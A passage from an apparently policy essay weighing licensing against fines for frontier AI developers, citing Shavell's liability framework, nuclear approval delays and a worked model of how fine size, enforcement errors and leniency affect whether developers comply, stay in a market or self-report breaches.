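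Even Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, includes a power to block models that threaten more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk with almost the same thresholds, so they don't explain why critics thought Anthropic's bill was so much weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today.

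### The case for staying with fines

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, who also analysed the judgment-proof problem, named four considerations for deciding when the state should regulate in advance and when it should rely on penalties after the event. The state should regulate in advance if companies cannot pay for the harm they do or are likely to escape a lawsuit. It should wait and penalise if companies know more than the regulator about risks and precautions, or if checking everyone would cost a great deal.

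The strongest of these points in favour of fines for AI is that a regulator may know too little to license models well. A licensing authority has to decide which tests are good enough for a new kind of model. If it lacks the staff, it will either approve what it doesn't understand or delay everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed pre-release check by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. The cost of checking every developer matters less because there are so few of them. The same paper counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that the government could assess that many itself, faster and more independently than private firms could.

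Delay is a serious drawback of requiring approval. The American company NuScale applied for approval of a small nuclear reactor at the end of 2016 and got its final certificate in January 2023. AI developers could not work with delays that long. Even a 90-day review would use up almost all of the leaders' advantage over open-weight models, and would hand that advantage to any foreign rival that did not have to wait. Officials also have a reason to be slow, since the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will hardly notice if a useful one arrives late.

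Licensing can also protect large companies from small ones. If a safety case costs €50m to prepare, that is 0.25% of annual sales for a developer with sales of €20bn, but 50 years' sales for a start-up that sells €1m a year. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and such a rule threatens a leading company less than its challengers. Congress could exempt small developers, but some of them may be able to build dangerous models.

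These are arguments against prior approval, and they do not show that a fine of 17% of turnover would be harmless. Courts and regulators make mistakes, particularly when the standard is as open as "reasonably practicable". Write *e* for the chance that a developer pays a fine although it complied. Complying is then worthwhile only when

(*p* − *e*) × *F* > *g*

If *e* is 5% a year, the fine in the example has to rise from 17% to 20% of turnover, and a developer that does everything right still loses an average of 1% of its turnover a year. Suppose Britain provides 4% of the developer's worldwide sales, and a quarter of that is profit. Its British profits are then also 1% of turnover, so it would do just as well to leave. If fines were capped at 3%, mistakes would cost it an average of only 0.15% of turnover a year, and it would stay. A medium-sized country that bases its fines on worldwide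 turnover therefore can't raise them as far as the EU or the United States can before developers have reason to leave. If the developer left, British users would lose the model but still face its worst risks.

Very high fines can also make developers more secretive. Suppose a developer discovers its own breach and has a 30% chance of being fined if it keeps quiet. If it reports the breach, the regulator will certainly fine it but take off a third. On average, reporting adds 37% of the full fine to what the developer pays. That is about 1% of turnover under a 3% ceiling, and 6% when the fine is 17% of turnover. A developer might accept losing 1% to protect its reputation, but would be unlikely to accept losing 6%.

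The regulator would have to cut the fine by more than 70% to make reporting the cheaper choice. Regulators in other fields have offered reductions that large. The European Commission gives full immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess, and American pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days normally escape any penalty. An AI regulator could copy the pilots' rule for honest mistakes, but it could not safely extend the rule to a developer that skipped its tests on purpose, because that developer could release the model, take the lead, and then confess.
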